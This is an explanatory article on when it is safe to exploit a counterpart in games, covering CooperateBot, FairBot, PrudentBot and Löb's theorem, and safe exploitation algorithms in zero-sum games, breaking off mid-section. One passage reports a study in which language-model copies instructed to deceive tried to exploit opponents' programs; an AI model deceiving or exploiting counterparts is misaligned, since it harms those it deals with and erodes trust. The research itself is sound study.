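# Exploitation in Bargaining: When It Is Safe to Exploit a Counterpart

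## What it means to exploit a counterpart

In game theory, a player exploits another by profiting from the way the other chooses. For example, an opponent can exploit a poker player who folds too often by bluffing, or a negotiator who accepts any offer by making bad ones. The question of when to exploit a weak or predictable counterpart comes up in bargaining theory, in the study of repeated games, and in work on programs that read each other's source code. A player who always exploits a counterpart when it is profitable can end up being exploited by someone else.

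Two simple opponents illustrate exploitation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, so the best response to CooperateBot is to defect. Davis's fable *Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* (2019) describes a game in which two players each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it named, and otherwise both get nothing. A 9-bot always names 9, so a player facing one does best by naming 1, and gets 1 while the 9-bot gets 9.

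A player who predicts what the other side will do and chooses the best response exploits CooperateBot but loses out to the 9-bot. The player follows the same rule in both encounters, and the opponents seem to be of the same kind, since neither program reacts to anything.

How much a player gains by adapting to its opponent can vary even within a single game. Suppose a program in the number-naming game always names 1. The best reply is 9, so a player who adapts takes nearly everything. Against a program that always names 5, the adapting player gets an even split, and against one that always names 9, it gets only 1. In general, an opponent that always names *k* leaves 10 − *k* for a player who adapts to it. Adapting is the right choice in each of these matches, taken on its own, but the gain depends entirely on the number the opponent always names.

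### Two games and their payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) describes game theory as the study of how strategic interactions produce outcomes with respect to the players' preferences, or utilities. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. Payoffs need not be money, and they already include any concern a player has for others. Barasz and colleagues point out that someone who cared enough about the other side's welfare would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because that concern would change the payoffs.

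Here is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with your payoff first in each pair:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The figures vary between writers. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses 2, 1, 3 and 0 where this table has 3, 1, 5 and 0. The order of the payoffs makes the game a dilemma. Defecting on a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector gives the lowest. The number-naming game is a version of what economists call the Nash demand game, or the demand game.

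A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff given the other player's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to either choice, since it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In the demand game, the best response to a demand of *k* is to demand 10 − *k*.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player can gain by switching alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection. The demand game has a whole row of them: every pair of numbers that adds up to exactly 10, from 0 and 10 through 5 and 5 to 10 and 0. (There is also a silly one in which both players name 10. Both get nothing, and neither can fix it alone.)

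An outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated, and this is why the Prisoner's Dilemma is famous. The other three outcomes in the table are Pareto optimal, including the two where only one player defects. In the demand game, every split that adds up to exactly 10 is Pareto optimal.

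Neither notion is a test for exploitation, because a split of 9 and 1 is also an equilibrium and Pareto optimal. But equilibrium does distinguish the two encounters. CooperateBot gets 0 against a defector and could have had 1 by defecting, so by the ordinary standard it is playing badly. A player who names 1 against a 9-bot could not have done better with any other number, yet it gets only a tenth of the pie. We call such a player a *yielder*, which names 1 when it predicts a 9 and 5 when it meets another yielder.

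Many people are attracted to the principle that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents." Binmore reached this conclusion in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), in a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote. He was criticizing theories in which a rational player assumes that everyone else reasons as it does. He compared such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses, and who explains that his play was correct and would have won if the others had played correctly too. In the same passage, Binmore imagines players as computing machines that exchange their Gödel numbers, which amount to their source code, before the game starts. Barasz and colleagues note that he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational even in that setting.

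The principle is clear enough for CooperateBot but much less helpful for the 9-bot, because whether naming 9 is bad play depends on the other player. Against someone who names 5, it is terrible, since both get nothing. Against a yielder, it is a best response, because the yielder adapts to the demand.

### Three meanings of "exploitable"

People who write about exploitation measure it against different baselines, and they don't always notice.

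The oldest use of the term is in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Every finite two-player game of this kind has a *value*, which is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent. If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1 and a loss scores −1, the value is 0, and a player can guarantee it by choosing each move at random with equal probability. A strategy is exploitable to the extent that its average payoff falls below the value against an opponent who plays the best response to it. A player who always plays rock loses 1 point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. A player who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of only a quarter of a point per round to the same opponent, who wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them. Exploitability in this sense measures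 a strategy's worst case, which can differ from its result in an actual match. Always playing rock, for example, wins every round against an opponent who always plays scissors.

Outside zero-sum games, the closest equivalent of the value is the most that a player can guarantee itself no matter what the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that is 1, by defecting. In the demand game it is 0, because the other player can always name 10. Barasz and colleagues use a similar idea when they call an agent unexploitable if no other agent can defect against it while it cooperates. With the payoffs in the table, this means never getting less than 1. This property is easy to achieve on its own, and even DefectBot has it. Their paper is about the harder problem of having it while still reaching mutual cooperation with some other agent.

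Bargaining theorists tend to set the baseline higher, at a fair share. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, calls an agent exploitable relative to a fair outcome if it accepts results in which it does worse than that outcome while the other side does better. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player 2 points per round instead of the usual 1. Cooperating throughout would give each player 12. The opponent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and the opponent 14, whereas refusing would lead to mutual defection and 8 each. Accepting gets you more than the 8 you can guarantee yourself, but it makes you exploitable relative to the fair outcome of 12, and anyone who can predict that you would accept has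 no reason to offer you anything better. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) uses the same baseline when it calls a player who concedes nearly the whole pie for the sake of peace an "exploitable sucker".

The weak spot here is the word "fair". Yudkowsky openly assumes a "magical" solution that supplies the fair point, because rescaling or shifting a player's utilities doesn't change its behaviour, so there is no canonical way to split them evenly. If two interchangeable players are dividing 10 units of money, 5 each is hard to argue with, but few real negotiations are that simple.

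In another usage, common in discussions of threats, exploitation has occurred only if the exploiter benefited. Nobody can exploit a rock by threatening it, because threats don't change what a rock does and so gain the threatener nothing, though someone can still smash the rock. The same is true of an agent that never gives in to threats. Others can hurt it, and some may, but they gain nothing from the way it makes choices.

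The exploiter must also have preferences, which makes some cases hard to judge. Readers of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about the demand game, argued over a rock resting on the accelerator of a car in a game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. One commenter said that the rock beats any intelligent opponent. Another objected that winning implies preferences, and a rock has none. The reply was that we could equally describe the rock as an agent that wants to win but can't do anything about it, since we would observe the same thing either way. That seems right about the observations, so whether a player is exploited, in this sense, can depend on a fact about the other side that never shows up in its play.

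Three encounters, put through all three tests, come out like this:

| Encounter | Less than it could guarantee? | Below a fair share while the other is above? | Does the other side benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (0) meets a defector (5) | Yes, 0 against 1 | Yes, 0 against 3 | Yes |
| A yielder (1) meets a 9-bot (9) | No, 1 against 0 | Yes, 1 against 5 | Only if someone wants the 9 |
| A player who names 5 (0) meets a 9-bot (0) | No, 0 against 0 | No, both are below 5 | No |

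CooperateBot is exploited under every test. The yielder's case is disputed because it got one unit more than it was guaranteed but less than its fair share, and whether the 9-bot exploited it depends on which of the two is the baseline. Under the third test, there is no exploiter if the 9-bot is just a rock with a 9 painted on it. A player that insists on its fair share is not exploited under any test, but it ends up with less than the yielder.

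These disagreements mostly disappear in a zero-sum game where both sides care about the result, because any amount by which one player falls short goes to the other. They arise when both players can lose something together.

A usable definition has to draw on all three. To exploit an agent is to gain from the way it chooses while leaving it worse off than a stated baseline, which is either the value of the game or a fair share. Exploiting someone in this sense doesn't necessarily mean taking unfair advantage of them in the moral sense, which depends on things like need, deception and what people owe one another, and can't be determined from payoffs alone.

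### When one choice depends on another

A best response is defined against a fixed choice by the opponent. CooperateBot's choice is fixed, and so is the 9-bot's. Other opponents' choices can vary with the player's own, even when the player's choice has no causal effect on theirs.

Soares and Fallenstein use the case of two identical deterministic programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, each knowing that the other is a copy. Neither can influence the other, but both must give the same output, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. With the payoffs in the table above, cooperating yields 3*p* on average, and defecting yields 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. Defecting looks like the only sensible choice because its average is higher by *p* + 1 whatever *p* is, but these averages include impossible outcomes in which the two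 programs choose differently.

The two choices are *logically dependent*, meaning that they are linked because they come from the same or related computations, or because one computation predicts the other. The link need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that matches your action 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With these payoffs, cooperating with that opponent earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 1.4. Cooperating earns more when the match rate is above five in seven, about 71%.

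Decision theories treat such links differently. A follower of causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, treats the copy's move as fixed, and defects. A follower of evidential decision theory asks what to expect given each choice, and cooperates because cooperating is excellent evidence that the copy does too. Followers of logical decision theories, a family that includes updateless decision theory, ask what would follow if the computation behind the choice produced a given output everywhere it runs, and cooperate because the copy runs the same computation.

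Decision theorists still disagree about this, and many hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational. The logical approach was also incomplete, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2014. Nobody had a satisfactory formal account of what "would follow" if a program gave an output that it does not give, or a general way to recognise one algorithm inside another when it is written in a different language.

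The dispute makes no difference for CooperateBot and a plain 9-bot. Your choice isn't linked to what either bot does, so all three approaches recommend defecting against CooperateBot and naming 1 to the 9-bot. But the two bots can differ in why their choices were fixed. It would be odd for a designer to build a CooperateBot in the hope of profiting from players who defect on it, but it makes sense to build a 9-bot if the designer expects the people it meets to yield. In that case, the 9 depends on the designer's prediction that they will yield, even though the 9-bot itself predicts nothing.

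## Testing whether the other player's choice depends on yours

A player facing a cooperator would like to know whether the cooperator would still cooperate with a defector. In an ordinary one-shot game, the player can't find this out before choosing. Game theorists have therefore studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two designers each submit a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The programs play once, for the usual payoffs. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz named the solution a *program equilibrium*, which is a pair of programs such that neither designer could do better by submitting a different one.

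Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 independently found a program that can cooperate here without any risk. The program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each, and a designer who swaps one of them for anything else gets at most 1, because the remaining CliqueBot will defect. CliqueBot also gets 5 against CooperateBot. But it defects against any program that differs from it, even by a comment. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the same work, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out that Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other.

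A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy whatever the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld, whom the podcast AXRP interviewed about program equilibrium in episode *49* (2026), works on programs that avoid this problem. One of them cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. The chain of simulations then ends after about 1/ε steps on average, and two of these programs cooperate with each other. The drawback is that DefectBot gets 5 instead of 1 with probability ε. The program also never exploits CooperateBot, because it copies CooperateBot's cooperation.

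### How FairBot cooperates with itself

Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead of simulations. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it can't. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, which are rich enough to express statements about what a program outputs. Write X(Y) = C for "X cooperates when it reads Y's code", and □φ for "PA has a proof of φ". FairBot (FB) is then the program for which, whatever the opponent X,

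FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, provided that PA proves only true statements. Its behavior against a copy of itself is much less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and it seems consistent either for both to find a proof and cooperate or for both to find none and defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what a version of FairBot with a limited search would do against a copy of itself. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof and defect.

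Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows why they were wrong. By this theorem, if PA can prove the conditional "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA can prove φ itself. PA can therefore prove the conditional only for statements it can already prove, although it may seem that it should be able to do so for any φ, since whatever PA proves is surely true.

Take two FairBots, possibly with different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev first worked out in an unpublished draft, runs as follows:

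1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A. PA can prove both conditionals by inspecting the code.
2. Putting them together, if A and B are both provable, then both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), which is exactly the conditional that Löb's theorem needs.
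5. So PA proves A ∧ B. The proof exists, each FairBot finds it, and they cooperate.

The argument does not assume that the two programs have the same text, so a FairBot written in BASIC will cooperate with one written in the language of recursion theory. CliqueBots could not cooperate when their programs differed.

Two FairBots cooperate because a proof triggers cooperation and the absence of one triggers defection. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. This program never exploits anyone, but the same reasoning, with defection in place of cooperation, gives a proof that two of them will defect against each other. Each finds the proof and defects, so they get 1 each, while two FairBots get 3 each.

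### PrudentBot's extra check

FairBot's test also makes it cooperate with CooperateBot. The proof that CooperateBot cooperates follows directly from its code, without Löb's theorem. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, getting 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. FairBot checks only whether its opponent will cooperate, not whether the opponent would still have cooperated with a defector.

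Barasz and colleagues count this as a defect, and anticipate the complaint that kindness to a trusting opponent is a virtue. They reply with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, which would infect your friends and help the virus to spread. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but cold viruses hardly ever do. On paper this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return. They add that if the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with it. So the case for exploiting CooperateBot assumes that its choice doesn't depend on yours and that you don't care about it for its own sake.

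PrudentBot (PB) cooperates only if its opponent passes two checks. There must be a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and there must also be a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot (DB). The DefectBot check uses a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. In the notation above, with ⊥ for a contradiction, so that ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA,

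PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D])

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot check because it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and gets 5. FairBot passes because it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot then has only FairBot's condition left to check, which is whether there is a proof that the other side will cooperate. The two programs therefore cooperate by the same five steps as before. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots pass each other's check and cooperate in the same way.

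PrudentBot uses the stronger system, PA+1, for the DefectBot check because FairBot defects against DefectBot when it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Ruling that out means asserting that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent), but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot did all its checking in PA, it could never confirm that FairBot, or another PrudentBot, defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both. Systems stronger than PA+1 also work for the DefectBot check, and Barasz and colleagues note that they could let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe.

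The table gives each row program's payoff against each column program, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

PrudentBot outscores FairBot only against CooperateBot, so the two do equally well in a population without CooperateBots. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could matter more over time than the single match implies, because they might drive CooperateBots out of a population, leaving DefectBots with nobody to exploit.

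PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats a third program, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of programs called *modal agents*, some check of this kind is needed to provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. A modal agent's moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are all modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because it responds to the text of the code. Suppose a modal agent considers only the match it is in. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot's cooperation in return is also provable. CooperateBot's cooperation is provable too, so the agent can't distinguish the two opponents and must also cooperate with CooperateBot. The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes a design that considers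 only the actual match, uses a weak and a strong proof system, and defects against CooperateBot, but the post claims cooperation with only some versions of FairBot.

### "Exactly when you do"

PrudentBot seems to break the rule that you should cooperate if you can prove that your opponent cooperates exactly when you do. Many people find this rule obvious, and it sounds like what you should do with a copy of yourself, but a program that follows it literally will cooperate with CooperateBot.

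To see why, let *p* stand for "I cooperate with CooperateBot". CooperateBot provably cooperates, so the statement "CooperateBot cooperates if and only if I do" is equivalent to *p*. A program that obeys the rule cooperates if it can prove that statement, which amounts to □*p* → *p*. By Löb's theorem, *p* is provable, so the program finds the proof and cooperates. The statement it relied on is true because the program acted on it, and would have been false if the program had defected.

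The reply to the objection is that the rule uses the wrong "if". In logic, a *material* conditional "if P then Q" is true whenever Q is true, whether or not P has anything to do with it. The decision should depend instead on a counterfactual, namely whether the opponent would have defected if I had. CooperateBot would not have. A program defined by Critch and colleagues illustrates the difference. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation materially implies the opponent's. It works well against other programs that reason about their opponents, and it cooperates with a copy of itself. But CooperateBot's cooperation can be proved outright, so any statement materially implies it, and this program also fails to exploit CooperateBot.

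PrudentBot's DefectBot check is a rough substitute for the missing counterfactual, which there is no agreed way to formalise in general. Suppose a designer adds one line to CooperateBot that makes it defect if it reads the exact code of DefectBot. The new program would still cooperate with PrudentBot unconditionally, so PrudentBot could safely defect and take 5. But the program passes both checks, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets only 3, which means the extra line protects the program from exploitation by PrudentBot.

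### Opponents that punish you for how you treat others

PrudentBot does best in the table, but no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues hoped for a better result among modal agents, which can't single out an opponent by the text of its code, but they found several obstacles there too.

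For any two modal agents that ever behave differently, a third cooperates with one and defects against the other. One such agent is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore scores 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot score 1 each because they defect against DefectBot.

JustBot cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with *FairBot*. This is the same test FairBot uses, so the two make the same move against every opponent. But the test doesn't check how the opponent will treat JustBot itself. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code, and defects against everything else, will get 5 against JustBot, while JustBot gets 0. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents have to treat programs that behave identically in the same way. JustBot is therefore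 safe against modal agents but exploitable by some other programs, so any claim that a program is unexploitable has to specify the opponents it might meet.

Some opponents are also hard to predict. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of them, the WaitFairBots, in which a number K sets how strong a proof system one needs to show that they will cooperate. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with a WaitFairBot once K is large enough, while CooperateBot gets a payoff of 3 from all of them.

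The punishment that bears most directly on exploitation is punishment for exploiting CooperateBot. The rules of an online contest, the *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, include a sample entry a few lines long that cooperates with you if and only if you would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates. Against this entry, FairBot gets 3. PrudentBot gets 1, because it would have defected against the cooperator. With the payoffs used here, PrudentBot earns 2 points more than FairBot from each CooperateBot it meets and 2 points less from each of these punishers, so it comes out ahead only if CooperateBots are the more common of the two. The punisher has a weakness of its own, since a program that cooperates with that one particular cooperator and defects otherwise will exploit it. (In the contest itself, which had 21 entries, the three top scorers ignored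 their opponents' code and chose at random.)

Punishment can also spread through a chain of opponents. Let level 0 be CooperateBot, and let the program at each higher level simulate you against the program one level down and copy what you did. PrudentBot defects at level 0, so the level 1 program defects against it, PrudentBot defects in return, and this repeats at every higher level. Against levels 0 to 4, PrudentBot gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9. FairBot cooperates throughout and gets 15. A program that defected at level 0 and cooperated from then on would get 5, then 0, then 3 at each remaining level, for a total of 14, still less than FairBot. Defection does no harm only at level 4, because no program above it copies the move. Whether to exploit a program that cooperates unconditionally can thus depend on whether other programs condition their moves on what you do to it.

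Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough in practice. They say that many things in nature behave without predicting anything, and that some agents act on predictions of the agent they are facing, but they would not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise on its own. That is plausible for TrollBot, but less plausible for programs such as JustBot that punish the exploitation of cooperators. People often care how a prospective partner has treated others, and the tournament's sample entry shows that such a program takes little code to write.

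### Programs with limited computing power

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. Critch and colleagues study a bounded FairBot that searches every proof up to *k* characters long. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. They use a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two of these programs cooperate with each other whenever *k* is large enough.

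The limit matters more for programs that cooperate by default. If *k* is 10, a program that cooperates unless it can prove defection will cooperate with DefectBot and get 0, because no proof of DefectBot's defection fits within the limit. If *k* is a billion, it finds a proof and defects. The bounded FairBot can never get 0, but it will defect if its opponent's code is too tangled to verify within the limit, even if the opponent would have cooperated, so a cooperative opponent does better when its code is easy to read.

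The method also works with some randomness. In another version, the program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. When two such programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80% when *q* is 90%.

It is less clear whether PrudentBot still works with limited computation. Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that all their theorems would hold for bounded versions with the right parameters. Critch and colleagues doubted that existing results in logic were enough to prove this, and listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. They couldn't even settle what happens when the bounded FairBot meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent defects. They conjecture that FairBot exploits this program, but a proof seems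 to require reasoning about one program's search running out. PrudentBot would face a similar difficulty, because it must confirm that FairBot searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. If PrudentBot ran out of time on this check, it would defect against an opponent that was ready to cooperate, and each player would get 1 instead of 3.

The search can also be slow, because going through all strings up to a given length takes time exponential in that length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can search in any order, and if both happen to try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run a bounded FairBot against a copy of itself using existing proof software, but they had not built one.

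### Language models as readers of code

Language models can read code without formally proving anything about it, and researchers began testing them in these games in 2025. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by giving models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. This is close to asking which strategies would exploit CooperateBot. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

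They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a grid game about collecting coins. After each match, each copy saw its opponent's program and could rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often, according to a model used as a judge, but the cooperative copies lost only moderate amounts to them. According to the same judge, the cooperative copies favoured defences against their opponents' earlier programs.

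Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types spread. In the coin game, the pure payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a cooperative or a deceptive population could be stable. None of this is really a test of FairBot's reasoning, because the matches lasted ten rounds and the programs mostly inspected their opponent's code in the first match, then relied on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move and would have appeared many times in the model's training data.

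*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) uses a language model to compute best responses. The model reads the opponent's program, treats it as fixed, and revises its own program until it scores well against the opponent's. This worked in the paper's test games, where the players mainly need to coordinate. Like any best responder, such a method should exploit CooperateBot and yield to a 9-bot.

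## Exploiting weak play in zero-sum games without risking a loss

FairBot and PrudentBot can read their opponent's code, but a poker player usually has only past hands to go on. Those hands are poor evidence if the opponent knows that someone is studying them. In repeated zero-sum games, game theorists can define safety exactly by using the value of the game, *v*, as a floor. A method of play is *safe* if its expected payoff averages at least *v* per round against every possible opponent, including one that knows the method and plans around it. Playing an equilibrium strategy every round is always safe. *Safe exploitation* means departing from equilibrium to profit from a weak opponent while still guaranteeing *v*.

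### Feigned weakness

Suppose you are playing rock-paper-scissors for 1 point a round, and you start by choosing at random. Your opponent plays rock ten times in a row. You conclude that it always plays rock, and switch to paper. In round 11 it plays scissors, and it keeps playing scissors until you notice. Every move averages 0 against someone who chooses at random, so the opponent lost nothing on average by playing rock ten times, and it comes out ahead by whatever it wins after round 10.

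Waiting for a hundred rocks wouldn't help, since the opponent can wait too. No method of exploitation is safe in this game. Any such method must sometimes depart from equal probabilities. Before the first round in which it might do so, the opponent averages 0 whatever it plays. In that round, an opponent who knows the method can play the best response and win something on average. It can then choose at random for the rest of the match, which holds you to an average of 0 in those rounds. Your expected total is therefore below 0, so the only safe method is to choose at random in every round, even against someone who always plays rock.

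One option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an algorithm that maintains a set of strategies the opponent might be using and keeps its expected payoff above the safe level "with a high probability". This guarantee is reasonable against an opponent with settled habits, but less reassuring against one that chose its early moves to mislead, because those moves are a poor guide to its later ones.

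Another approach is to exploit the opponent without a guarantee of safety. In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm modeled the opponent by combining an equilibrium strategy with the frequencies of the opponent's actions. They played a best response to that model and updated both during the match. The method needed only a few hands to start exploiting opponents, but nothing limited its losses if the model was wrong. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, recount that the same paper conjectured that safe exploitation was impossible. Ganzfried and Sandholm later disproved this.

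### Gifts

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) disproved this claim. The disproof relies on the fact that players can feign weakness without lowering their expected payoff in rock-paper-scissors, but not in many other games.

An opponent's strategy is a *gift* if you have an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. That equilibrium strategy gets you exactly *v* against a best response, so it gets you more than *v* against a gift, and it is still safe to play. Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because your only equilibrium strategy is to play each move with equal probability, and every strategy is a best response to that.

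Suppose the opponent also has a fourth move, "forfeit", which gives you half a point whatever you play. Forfeiting is a *dominated* move, meaning that the opponent has a better option whatever you play, since choosing at random among the other three moves loses nothing on average. The value of the game is still 0, and your only equilibrium strategy is still to choose at random among rock, paper and scissors. But each time the opponent forfeits, you gain half a point without taking any risk. Poker has many dominated moves, such as folding the best possible hand when facing a bet.

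### Risking only what you have won in expectation

A gift gives you something to gamble with. Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithm RWYWE, short for "risk what you've won in expectation", keeps a running total *k* of how far you are ahead of the value of the game, starting from 0. Call a strategy *ε-safe* if its expected payoff in a round is at least *v* − ε against any opponent. In each round you do the following:

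1. Among all the *k*-safe strategies, choose the one that does best against your current model of the opponent.
2. Play it, and observe the opponent's move.
3. Add to *k* the expected payoff of your strategy against that move, minus *v*.

In symbols, if σ is your strategy for the round and *a* is the opponent's move, the update is

*k*(next) = *k* + *u*(σ, *a*) − *v*

where *u*(σ, *a*) is an average over your own randomisation. It is what your strategy earns on average against the opponent's move, which can differ from what you happened to win.

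Here are five rounds of the extended game. You expect rock throughout, and the opponent springs its trap in round 4.

| Round | *k* before | Your chances of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent plays | Expected payoff | *k* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Forfeit | +1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | Rock | +3/4 | 5/4 |
| 4 | 5/4 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | −1 | 1/4 |
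| 5 | 1/4 | 1/3, 7/12, 1/12 | Scissors | −1/4 | 0 |

In round 3 you have half a point to risk. Your best play against rock is then paper three quarters of the time and rock the rest, because scissors would beat this mixture by exactly half a point on average. By round 4 you have enough to risk playing paper every time. The opponent then plays its best response in rounds 4 and 5, which brings your expected total back to 0, the value of the game. If it had kept playing rock in those two rounds, you would have finished 3¼ points ahead.

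This method is safe because you never play a strategy that could lose more than *k* relative to *v*, so *k* never falls below 0. Since *k* is your total expected payoff so far minus *v* for each round, your expected total never falls below *v* per round. The opponent can still feign weakness, but only by giving up some payoff first, and it can't win back more than it gave up.

A more cautious algorithm in the same family plays an equilibrium strategy until *k* covers the worst-case loss from a full best response, and only then switches to that response. In round 3 of the table, *k* was only a half and playing paper every time risks a whole point, so this algorithm would still have been choosing at random and would have gained nothing from the rock.

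Jeary and Turrini describe an algorithm from before 2015 that also adjusts how much it will risk during play, but adds a small allowance each round, such as 1/*t* points in round *t*. This lets it exploit an opponent even if there are no gifts. Over 1,000 rounds the allowances total about 7.5 points, or less than a hundredth of a point per round, and the average shrinks towards 0 as the match gets longer. The method is therefore safe in the limit, but it can fall short of the game's value in a match of any fixed length.

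### Why lucky winnings don't count

Setting *k* to your actual winnings isn't safe, though it may seem more natural because you would gamble only with points you already have. Two rounds of plain rock-paper-scissors show why.

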